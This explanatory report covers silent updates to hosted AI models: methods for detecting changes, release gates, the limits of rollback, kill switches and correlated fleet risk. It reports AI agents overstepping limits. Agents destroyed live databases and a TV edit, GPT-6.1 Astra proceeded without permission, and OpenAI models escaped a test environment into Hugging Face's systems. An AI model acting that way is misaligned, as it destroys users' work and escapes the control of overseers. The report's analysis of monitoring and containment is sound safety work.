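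The retailer is in much the same position. If a change raises the program's error rate from 2 to 3 percent, staff need to check about 3,800 decisions to detect the increase reliably. The program makes that many decisions in a morning, but staff checking 100 a day need 38 days, and by then the program has made 3,800 extra mistakes.

The retailer can reduce these numbers. If it already knows the old error rate precisely from long experience, it needs to check only about half as many new decisions. It can also run both versions on the same complaints. Both will tend to get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong, so less of the difference between their scores will come from differences in the complaints they were given. In 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that this reduced the number of test items needed by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of one model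 are probably more alike than two models on a leaderboard, so the reduction could be larger, but the retailer needs either access to the old version or a record of its answers. Running each item several times can also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on one set of maths problems, much of the uncertainty came from models giving different answers to the same question.

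Checking every day increases the numbers again. At 5 percent significance, a daily test would produce about 18 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. Statistical methods designed for continuous checking avoid this by requiring stronger evidence. In Kotawala's analysis, these methods roughly doubled the threshold, which would raise the 2,940 in the example to about 8,500.

AI researchers have often neglected these calculations, although *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended them. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for doing them, warns that a gap of two percentage points on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is frequently no larger than random variation.

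Customers usually have much smaller tests than that. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends a set of 50 to 200 cases, so that a team can run it after every change. With 200 cases for each version, a test can reliably detect a drop from an 80 percent success rate only if the rate falls to about 68 percent or lower. Commey also gives a rough guideline of 400 to 600 cases for detecting a five-point difference. That is about right for a fall from 95 to 90 percent, but only around half of what the formula requires for a fall from 80 to 75 percent.

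### Updates that help on average and hurt in places

Developers met this problem soon after they began building on hosted models. In an early account of it, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) tested how accurately five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023 labeled comments as toxic or harmless. They tried four differently worded prompts on two collections of comments and treated each pair of models as a possible update. With the prompt unchanged, the newer model was less accurate in 58.8 percent of the combinations, and in most of those, accuracy fell by more than five points.

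One of these updates was silent for customers who used the floating name "gpt-3.5-turbo". Between the March and June 2023 versions, accuracy on one collection fell by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but rose with a prompt that included two worked examples. The update could therefore have made the model less accurate for one customer and more accurate for another, depending on their prompts.

An update could raise the overall score and still introduce errors. In 87.9 percent of the cases where accuracy rose, the newer model got at least one comment wrong that the older one had got right. A few such reversals are normal and may not matter. But in a collection of discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 90 percent of the reversals were on toxic discussions, which a moderator would care about most and which made up only 42.5 percent of the total. Ma and colleagues therefore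 recommend testing slices, or groups of similar cases, because a single overall score is too coarse and individual answers change too often to be useful warnings.

The 58.8 percent figure is a poor guide to how often updates do harm today, because the models are old and most of the pairs were openly different products that a customer would have had to choose to switch between. Accuracy was also an odd measure for the other collection, where 95.9 percent of the comments were harmless, so a program that called every comment harmless would have been more accurate than every model with every prompt. There is stronger evidence that one update affects different prompts and different kinds of input unevenly.

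A decline is harder to detect when it affects only one type of complaint. If complaints about damaged goods make up 5 percent of the retailer's total, 100 random checks a day include about five of them. Detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent among those complaints would take more than a year and a half, unless staff picked them out to check.

### What providers tell their customers

Customers would have less to detect if providers announced every change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored the public documentation of nine providers. Eight published release notes, but at most four documented how a model's behaviour changed between versions. Providers gave much more attention to launches and price changes. None of the seven providers that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was using.

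No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one described in the provider's published safety tests. Outsiders had to trust that the model name in a response was accurate. Abraham and Bucknall cite Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, as evidence that providers could do better. Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so any alteration would produce a different code.

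They also found that six of the nine had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the relevant clauses forbid using the service to build competing products. A retailer testing its own refund program probably has little to fear from these terms, but a researcher who wants to monitor many models and publish the results might hesitate.

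### Detecting that a model has changed

Outsiders can watch for changes by repeatedly running the same benchmark, but this gets expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper's own method needs only one token of output. The researchers send the prompt "x" and record the log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates for that token. Some providers return these with the output. Log probabilities show how close the other candidates came to being picked, which the text alone does not, and they shift even when a change to the weights is too small to alter the text.

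The log probabilities of tokens also shift slightly when nothing has changed, for instance because a request shares a machine with different traffic. To allow for this, Chauvin and colleagues collect several responses from each of two periods, average each token's log probability within each period, and measure the gap between the two sets of averages. They then shuffle all the responses into two random groups and measure the gap again, repeating this many times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, something has probably changed.

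The researchers tested this on five small models whose weights anyone can download. They made 290 altered copies by training the models a little further, adding random noise to the weights, or deleting some of the weights. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one adjustment of the weights in response to one example. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power and makes much smaller adjustments.

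Each method's score is the chance that it rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 overall, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a method that compares longer pieces of text. The margins of error for the top two overlap, so the clearest advantages of log probability tracking are its lower cost and its sensitivity to the smallest changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

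A limitation is that many providers do not return log probabilities. The researchers tried every model on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. They counted each provider's copy of a model as a separate endpoint, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers had asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not share details, so it is unclear how many were real. The count may also be too low. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed small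 changes that the laboratory version would have caught.

Several of the same researchers have since found a method that does not need log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. A small change to the weights does not alter the answer to an ordinary prompt, because one token is well ahead. With a border input, tiny variations in the arithmetic determine which token is picked, so the answer keeps switching between the two. Even a slight change to the weights will usually put one token far enough ahead to stop the switching.

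The paper also shows mathematically why this works. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for a prompt with one clearly most likely output, but for almost any kind of change to the weights, it grows without limit when the top outputs are exactly tied.

The B3IT method starts by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer, called border inputs. It records 50 answers to each of these as a baseline. Later checks send five border inputs three times each and compare the answers with the baseline. If a border input has two equally likely answers, three answers will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so relying on a single input would often raise a false alarm. The chance that all five inputs do this at once is about one in a thousand.

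In laboratory tests on nine models, B3IT scored 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67, about 30 times as much. B3IT scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, while a much smaller share returned log probabilities. They included only endpoints costing at most 50 cents per million tokens on average, so border inputs could be less common on the most capable models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this hid the first output token.

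The study monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. The study counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, so it would have missed a fault as short as the stray characters that affected Claude Opus for about three days in August 2025.

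*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for the related risk that a company reselling access to a model secretly substitutes a cheaper one. When asked to pick a letter, number or colour at random, a model gives some answers more often than others, and the common answers differ from model to model. The test sends the reseller's model 250 requests, divided among five such questions, and compares the answers with those from a trusted source. Each audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A customer who saved a model's answers could use the same test later to check whether the model had changed.

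A different system prompt or setting can also trigger this test when the model is the same, and Miao and colleagues cannot tell from the answers whether the model itself changed. This is a problem for someone accusing a reseller of fraud, but the retailer may benefit from a test that detects both kinds of change, since a changed system prompt can do as much damage as changed weights.

All of these methods can miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, a monitor making 15 requests a day would have had an 11 percent chance of hitting the fault on a given day. A one-token prompt cannot reproduce the long idle sessions in which Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues argue that changes rarely leave the first token unaffected. This is plausible for new weights but less so for changes to the product layer.

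### Testing whether the change matters

None of these monitors can show whether a change did harm. A fine-tuning step that changes no refund decisions can set off the same alarm as one that makes the model too generous with refunds. The retailer has to test its own refund program to find out whether the change matters.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that customers test each update before deploying it. The customer first writes a "production contract", which states in measurable terms what the program must do. It then groups its tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause and sets a threshold for each group. If an update misses any threshold in this "release gate", the customer holds it back for review. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95 percent of its database tests, format its output correctly every time, and never write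 code with a security violation.

With the toxic comments, a gain in one group hid a loss in another. A separate threshold for each group prevents this. The retailer might have one group for routine refunds, another for refunds above the fifty-dollar cap, and a third for customers trying to trick the program. The thresholds could come from Shelby's tolerances for correctness.

Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each by hand three to five times. Database and login code stayed reliable across models, but output that required a fixed data format did not. One model wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and another added extra information around its output. A person might not mind either, but a program that requires a particular format would probably fail.

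They also describe a database function that passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next, which they think suggests a silent change to the infrastructure. Chance is at least as good an explanation. If a model passes each test 90 percent of the time, it will pass all five tests one day and fail at least one of five the next about a quarter of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and have no systematic way to tell whether a set of tests covers enough. Even with a threshold of zero violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 11 percent after 25 runs without a violation, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 such runs.

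A release gate also works only if the customer can refuse the update. With a pinned version, the retailer can test the new model for weeks while the old one keeps handling refunds. With a floating name, or a change that a pin does not cover, the new behaviour is already live when the tests run. The tests can then only detect a fault, and the retailer must switch to a fallback to block the change.

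Even a modest set of tests is enough to detect a large failure. When Commey added generic advice to the prompt of a small open model that answered questions from supplied documents, the number of answers that passed the checks on citations and content fell from 26 out of 30 to 9 out of 30. The advice would have looked harmless to most people reading it, much like the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts.

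These tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and no customer would have thought to test for goblins. Commey recommends adding every failure found in live use to the test set, which should catch the same fault if it returns. New kinds of failure will still reach customers first, unless someone notices them by reading outputs without a particular test in mind.

Customers can get more from these methods by combining them. The retailer could run a cheap monitor every hour and run its full set of tests only when the monitor detects a change. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, it would run the full tests about once a year for each model. It could then afford to check several thousand decisions each time, and would need to allow for far fewer false alarms than with daily tests. It would also know roughly when the change happened, and so which decisions to recheck. It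 would still need some routine checks for the intermittent faults that the monitor misses.

### Whether AI faults are harder to detect

These monitors further weaken Bassill's complaint about the lack of a baseline. Anyone can record a baseline for most of the cheap endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues studied, and learn within about a day that the model has changed. This costs at most a few dollars a year. In this narrow sense, a silent change to a model's weights can be easier to detect than CrowdStrike's dormant flaw was before 19 July.

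A harmful change is much harder to recognise than a crash, unless the harm is large. Shelby's worry applies fully to a decline of a few percentage points. The providers have far more traffic than any customer and could collect 3,000 outputs in seconds, but they would still need to know which outputs were wrong. A provider reading the retailer's refund decisions would often not know the retailer's policy.

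The retailer can get some warning by counting refunds, without judging any decisions. If it normally refunds half of all complaints and the share rose to 51 percent, it could detect the rise after about 20,000 decisions, or two days. But a batch of faulty kettles could cause the same rise, so someone would still have to read the complaints to find out whether the model had caused it.

None of these studies followed a customer through a harmful update, so the detection times here are calculated rather than observed. They also apply only if somebody is checking, and a business that has cut its complaints staff may have nobody left to read 100 decisions a day.

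## What a changed model can do with its access, and what a rollback leaves unrepaired

How much harm a faulty update does before anyone notices depends on what the model can access. A model that issues refunds, edits files and sends messages can do a lot of damage in three weeks, while one that drafts replies for staff to check can do little. Restoring the old version does not recover money the model has already refunded by mistake.

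### Kernel access and delegated access

CrowdStrike's sensor ran in the kernel, so its fault stopped the whole machine, but the fault did not delete files or send data to the wrong place. Goldman (2024), in *A risky trade-off made CrowdStrike's outage so devastating*, quotes the security chief of an AI company, who blamed the design of Windows as well as CrowdStrike and argued that a third party should not be able to destabilise the kernel.

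A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the customer's computers keep working if it fails. The model affects the customer's business through delegated access, meaning the tools and credentials that the customer gives it, such as a key to the payments system, a login for an email account or permission to change code. CrowdStrike (2026), which now sells products for supervising agents, describes agents as having "employee-level access".

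When a model makes a bad decision, the systems it uses keep running. A payments system, for example, receives a correctly formatted request from an authorised program and makes the payment. CrowdStrike said in March 2026 that agents' actions on a computer often look the same as a legitimate user's.

The two kinds of access can overlap. Coding agents run commands on the customer's own computers, and an agent with an administrator's password could delete files that Windows needs. But the customer decides whether to give the agent that password, whereas the Falcon sensor came with kernel access.

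Customers can also limit delegated access, though some limits are much stronger than others. The retailer's $50 cap on refunds is in the system prompt, which a changed model might not follow. If the retailer puts the cap in the software that sends payments, no update to the model can remove it. The retailer could still lose up to $500,000 a day if the model refunded all 10,000 daily complaints. The program normally refunds about 5,000 complaints a day, so adding a limit of 5,500 refunds a day would hold the extra spending to about $25,000. Neither limit would stop a model from issuing 100 undeserved refunds a day.

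Other safeguards are part of the model's behaviour, and an update can weaken them without changing anything the customer has set up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic considers these pauses an important form of oversight. New weights could make them rarer, and OpenAI found this kind of problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, which went ahead without asking permission.

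People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, so they were probably still watching. But they learned when to step in by watching earlier versions, and a changed model may make mistakes in different situations. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) acknowledges that less oversight gives agents more room to misread what a user wants.

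Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from its API. Of these, 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. That second share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones. These figures may understate supervision, because Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review the work later. They suggest that most agents in early 2026 did not fit Mowshowitz's prediction of unsupervised AI with full control of machines, though some may have.

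### Agents that did lasting damage

A few companies have already lost important data to AI agents that had permission to be in their systems. In April 2026, three months of customer data at PocketOS disappeared in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that people online mostly blamed Crane. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the agent produced an apology afterward.

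A case from July 2026 is clearer evidence of lasting damage. Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the developer's backups restored only some of the data. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) treats the incident as a lesson in the damage unrestricted permissions can do. In October, an agent with access to a television production's server reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work.

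There is no sign that a pushed update caused any of these losses. They show how much harm one wrong action can do and how much access some customers already give AI models. An update could make the same mistake more likely for many customers at once.

If a million agents can each delete a live database, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so on a given day, about one company a day loses its data. An update that makes the mistake ten times more likely raises that to about ten companies a day, so about 40 lose their data before a rollback four days later. To outsiders, it would look as if various companies had happened to be careless with permissions that week.

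A staged rollout would probably miss it too. If the provider gave the update to 1 percent of those agents for a day, the chance of even one deletion would be about one in ten. The retailer's test cases would be no more likely to reveal a mistake that happens once in 100,000 agent-days. Rare and very harmful errors are therefore among the hardest to catch before everyone has the update.

### What a rollback restores

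The machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed were slow to repair because people had to go to them. The security chief of a New York law firm told Goldman that his firm used more than 30 security tools, and that suppliers could normally get a fix for a faulty update to thousands of computers the same day. This time, he said, someone had to walk to every computer.

Rolling back a hosted model needs none of this, and GPT-4o users did not have to repair anything when OpenAI restored the old version. The claim that AI changes are easier to reverse is correct for the model itself.

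Rolling back a model may not undo what it has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a program can always restore an agent's earlier context, the information it was working with, by cutting off the later part, but can reverse the agent's changes to the outside world only in some cases. An agent that paid a refund has left something to repair, while one that only looked up an order has not.

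*Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a design for agents that operate ordinary programs through their screens, places a "compensatable" category between reversible and irreversible actions. Deleting an archived account or completing a financial settlement is irreversible. Sending a mistaken notification is compensatable, because a second message can cancel it, although the first one still arrived. The design's undo screen marks the effects it cannot reverse, so that users don't think everything has been restored. A provider announcing a rollback could usefully list the effects that the rollback does not reverse.

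Engineers can undo a job with several steps by using a method called a saga. They divide the job into small transactions and write a compensating transaction for each. If an agent cancels an order, refunds the payment and puts the item back in stock, the compensating steps are to take the item out of stock, charge the customer again and reinstate the order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this method to agents, and requires explicit permission in advance for any action that has no compensating step, such as sending an email.

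It also warns that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that were active at the same time. By the time the retailer discovers the bad cancellation, another agent may have sold the item to someone else. Reinstating the order would then disappoint the second customer, and charging the first one again may fail or cause a complaint. The compensating steps must be ready before a fault occurs, because they are hard to work out afterwards for thousands of different jobs.

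#### Code and decisions

Code that a faulty model wrote keeps running after the provider withdraws the model. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can easily remove a bad change if they find it the same day. After a month, other code may depend on the change, and the program may have been saving wrong figures to a database every night. The team then has to repair the data as well as the code.

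Wrong decisions about people may be harder to repair. If a bank's model wrongly refuses someone credit, a rollback does not reopen the application, and the applicant has no reason to suspect a fault. The bank can reconsider its refusals if it kept the applications and knows when the faulty version was running, but by then the applicant may have gone months without credit or taken a more expensive loan elsewhere.

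#### Memory

Many agents now keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences, unfinished tasks and methods that worked before. After a rollback, the restored version still reads the notes that the faulty version wrote. Suppose the faulty version of the retailer's program records that a customer is trustworthy and needs no proof of damage. The restored version will find that note next month and may pay another refund because of it.

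*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents of this kind and warns that a stored summary can override newer evidence, and that an agent can repeat a method from one successful job in a situation where it no longer fits. Checking the current prompt does not help, because the problem is in what the agent has saved. Deleting the original note may not be enough if the agent has already used it to write a summary.

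To remove only the bad notes, a customer needs to know which version of the model wrote each one and which later notes drew on it. Ding and colleagues call this information provenance. A date on every note would help, since the provider could say when the faulty version was running. But Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the research they surveyed, which focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from bad entries. Commercial agents may handle rollback better, though the limited research on it is not a good sign. Restoring all of an agent's memory from before the update is simpler, but it also deletes everything true that the agent has learned since.

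#### Prompts rewritten for the faulty version

Customers may also change their own systems to cope with a fault. If the retailer notices that the model has become too generous, it might add an instruction to be sceptical and to refuse refunds without photographs. When the provider restores the old model, which was never too generous, the instruction makes it too strict, and it refuses refunds to shoppers who have broken kettles but no photographs.

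A rollback is also a pushed update, and it can break whatever people have adapted to the version it replaces. The retailer can avoid this by keeping its old prompt and restoring it when the rollback happens, but it has to know about the rollback. The longer a fault lasts, the more adjustments customers will have made.

### How much damage remains

An example with assumed numbers gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that a faulty update reaches 10,000 agents, that each takes 20 actions an hour day and night, and that the update adds three faulty actions to every hundred. If the provider rolls it back after four days, or 96 hours, the extra faulty actions come to

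10,000 × 20 × 96 × 0.03 = 576,000

If one in twenty of these is irreversible, 28,800 remain after even the best cleanup. A faster rollback reduces only the number of hours, but this makes a large difference, as the table shows. The last column uses a figure from Anthropic's study of tool calls, in which 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible.

| Time until rollback | Extra faulty actions | Permanent if one in twenty | Permanent if 0.8 percent |
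|---|---|---|---|
| 78 minutes | 7,800 | 390 | about 60 |
| 4 days | 576,000 | 28,800 | about 4,600 |
| 30 days | 4,320,000 | 216,000 | about 34,600 |

Anthropic's figure suggests that one in twenty is too pessimistic, but it covers all tool calls, including the many that only read a file or look something up. If four calls in five do this, the irreversible ones are 4 percent of those that change anything, close to one in twenty. Nearly half of the calls were also for software engineering, where it is usually easy to return to earlier code. The irreversible share would be higher for a fleet of agents that sends emails or makes payments.

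There are other reasons not to rely heavily on the 0.8 percent figure. Claude made the classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not check the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also cannot tell whether a trade that Claude orders really goes through, so some of the actions may have been simulated. The analysis looked at each call separately, so it would have missed a series of harmless-looking edits that together destroyed something. Finally, the figure describes agents under normal conditions. An update that makes a model overeager might add irreversible actions in particular, since those are the ones a cautious model would have asked about.

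The other 547,200 faulty actions in the four-day example are reversible, but someone has to find them among 19.2 million. Each agent took 1,920 actions, and the update made about 58 of them faulty. If a person needed one minute to check each action and two more to correct each reversible error, cleaning up after one agent would take about 34 hours. That is about 135 times as long as repairing a crashed computer in July 2024, if a technician needed 15 minutes for each computer.

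At that rate, the July 2024 repairs would still have taken longer in total, about 2.1 million hours compared with about 340,000, because there were far more computers than there are agents in the example. But an airline could not ignore a check-in computer that would not start, while it could easily decide that 34 hours of reading is too much for 58 mistakes and leave them uncorrected.

A customer that saved the agent's inputs can reduce the reading by running the same cases through the restored model and checking only those where the two versions disagree. If they disagree 5 percent of the time, a person has to review 96 actions per agent instead of 1,920. This should work well for refunds or credit applications, where each decision is mostly independent of the others. It works less well for an agent on a long job, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones, and the files or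 orders it was working on have since changed.

Counting actions also gives a stray email the same weight as a deleted database. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts a formula that banks use to estimate losses on loans, which multiplies the chance that a borrower defaults by the amount owed and by the share the bank would fail to recover. For an agent, the formula multiplies the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", or how much it can affect. If 28,799 of the permanent errors cost a dollar each and the last one destroys a database worth a million dollars, the database accounts for about 97 percent of the loss, and its owner might go out of business while most customers lose almost nothing.

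### Emergency stops

When an agent starts doing harm, its owner may want to stop it before anyone has worked out why. CrowdStrike launched the AI Kill Switch for this purpose on 3 November 2026. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the version available that day cuts an agent off from its models through a gateway, a server that the agent's requests pass through. The agent's program remains in place but gets no more decisions from the models. The provider and its other customers are unaffected.

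CrowdStrike's product page goes further, saying that the switch uses the Falcon sensor to terminate agents and prevent them from running again anywhere in the organisation. But according to EconoTimes, termination on individual computers was still to come and had no date. CrowdStrike's announcement is closer to EconoTimes' account, describing the launch as quick control over access to models and a foundation for wider containment.

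In *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, Subin (2026) reports that the software can detect what an agent is doing, but a person has to decide to cut the agent off and later to restore its access. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, compared the kill switch to a circuit breaker and called the choice "very binary".

No person would have made that decision in the nine seconds it took to lose PocketOS's data. A stop is more useful against a fault that repeats. In the example of 10,000 agents, stopping them after one day instead of four would reduce the permanent errors from 28,800 to 7,200. But someone must first notice the fault, and three extra mistakes in a hundred would give them little reason to stop the agents. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research company Gartner, made a similar point about speed of detection in remarks quoted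 by Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026). She also called the switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", since it might not reverse messages already sent or transactions already under way.

Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If an agent has cancelled a traveller's flight but not yet booked the replacement, stopping it then leaves the traveller with no flight. A well-designed system would finish or undo the job before stopping, as a saga does, but that takes time and may mean letting the faulty model continue.

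#### The cost of stopping everything

The more serious drawback is that stopping the agent turns a behavioural failure into an outage. An agent that was right 77 times in a hundred now does nothing. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm its mistakes do and on who can take over its work.

Suppose the retailer's staff can handle complaints at $5 each. Stopping the model would then cost $50,000 a day for 10,000 complaints. The faulty update causes 100 undeserved $50 refunds a day, which cost $5,000, so the retailer should leave the model running while it looks for a better option. Stopping the model would save money only if the update caused more than 1,000 undeserved refunds a day. If the model could delete the customer database, the retailer should probably stop it at the first sign of trouble.

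When a provider stops a model, all its customers lose it, including those for whom it was working well. This happened when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days. A provider may still have no good alternative if it finds a dangerous fault and has no sound earlier version to restore.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want the largest providers to be able to do this on demand. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can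 cause catastrophic harm.

The bill is aimed at catastrophes, not wrong refunds, and a long outage may well be acceptable to stop a catastrophe. But ordering the shutdown of a widely used model would itself disrupt many users at once, with less warning than most model retirements. If the fault is in the model's behaviour, throttling it instead reduces the good work along with the bad. Throttling makes more sense if the provider keeps full service for hospitals and emergency services, and if the fault isn't harming those customers.

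The customer's side carries a similar risk, because a control that can stop every agent in a company could do so by mistake, through a bad command or a faulty update to the control itself. CrowdStrike's plan to build such a control into the sensor that crashed 8.5 million machines would give a single supplier two ways to halt a customer's work. Requiring an administrator to trigger the stop makes accidents less likely, but would not prevent one caused by a software bug.

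#### Preventing the actions that cannot be undone

Nagaraj and Lee go further than Kaushik. They prove, within their mathematical model, that only prevention, and not detection or reversal, can hold down the risk of irreversible harm. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action before it happens. That assumption fits a deletion that takes nine seconds, but not a retailer that makes its staff approve each large refund. The approval step intercepts the payment, and the retailer might reasonably call it either review or prevention. Their numbers are also illustrative, so the result cannot be used to estimate how large the remaining risk is.

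The practical advice is still sound. Removing an agent's ability to delete the live database protects the customer from that mistake under every future version of the model, including untested ones. Separate backups that the agent cannot reach give similar protection for data, but not for money or messages. These measures make daily work somewhat less convenient, which is presumably why the developer in the Opus 5 case had not taken them.

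Customers can also build stops that remove only part of an agent's access. The retailer could withdraw the refund tool and still let the model draft replies and look up orders. If it costs $1 for a member of staff to review a proposed refund, reviewing all 5,000 a day costs $5,000. That is as much as the retailer would save if staff caught all 100 undeserved refunds, and a tenth of the cost of stopping the model. The retailer would have to set this up before the faulty update arrives, and keep enough staff who know how to judge a complaint.

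## Whether using several models or providers limits the damage

A customer can also try to limit the damage by using more than one model. If a faulty update makes one provider's model too generous, a retailer that sends it only a quarter of its complaints loses a quarter as much each day. The retailer could instead give one model all the work and keep a second provider as a spare, but the spare helps only after someone notices the fault, while splitting the work limits the daily loss from the start. Neither approach helps much if the other models fail in the same way.

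### Why a larger fleet on one model is no safer

Insurers rely on unrelated losses averaging out over many customers. Nagaraj and Lee of the Federal Reserve prove that when agents share a model, their losses do not average out this way.

They split each agent's loss in a given period into two parts. One is the agent's own bad luck, which is independent of every other agent's. The other comes from a common shock, such as a bad model update, which either happens in that period or doesn't. They then work out expected shortfall, which is the average loss per agent in the worst periods, say the worst 5 percent. As the fleet grows, this approaches

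M × p ÷ 0.05 + μ

Here M is the average loss per agent when the shock happens, p is the chance that it happens in a given period, and μ is the average loss from agents' own bad luck. The figure does not depend on the number of agents, so adding more cannot lower it further.

In their numerical example, M is 1, p is 3 percent and μ is 0.15. Out of 100 typical periods, the worst five include the three with a bad update, each with a loss of 1.15 per agent, and two ordinary ones, each with a loss of 0.15. These five average 0.75, about four times the long-run average of 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without bad updates, a large fleet's loss in its worst periods would be about 0.15, hardly more than in any other period.

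The proof assumes that the agents' own losses are independent and have the same distribution with a finite variance. It also assumes that the shock is no more common than the worst periods being counted (here 3 percent against 5 percent). Most importantly, it assumes that a bad update hits the whole fleet in the same period.

One of Nagaraj and Lee's examples is a fleet of software agents that share a model and can read, change, merge and deploy code. An update that worsens every agent's judgement might cause outages, which the company can reverse. It might also lead agents to delete a live database, which the company may not be able to reverse. Running more agents does not reduce this risk, but staged rollout does. With their illustrative numbers for irreversible harm, a bad update makes half of all agents do something irreversible, and the share of agents that do so averages 30 percent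 across the worst 5 percent of periods. If staging stopped the update at a fifth of the fleet, their formula would give about 7 percent.

No update so far has been nearly that destructive, and p is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a fleet may have had one such event in its history, or none, which makes p, the most important number, the hardest to estimate. Their theorem also includes only one shock, so it does not show how much a second model would help.

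### What four providers would change

A standard formula gives a rough answer. Suppose the retailer splits its complaints equally among m providers. Let σ² be the variance of its loss if it used only one of them, where variance measures how widely losses spread around their average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two providers' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the retailer's loss is then

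σ² × [(1 − ρ) ÷ m + ρ]

With four providers and a correlation of 0.3, the part in brackets is 0.7 ÷ 4 + 0.3 = 0.475, so 47.5 percent of the single-provider variance remains. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is measured in dollars and falls less, to 69 percent of its single-provider value. Adding providers shrinks (1 − ρ) ÷ m but not the ρ added to it, so at this correlation the variance can never fall below 30 percent of the single-provider variance.

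| Number of providers | Variance left if correlation is 0 | If correlation is 0.3 | If correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 47.5% | 70% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% |

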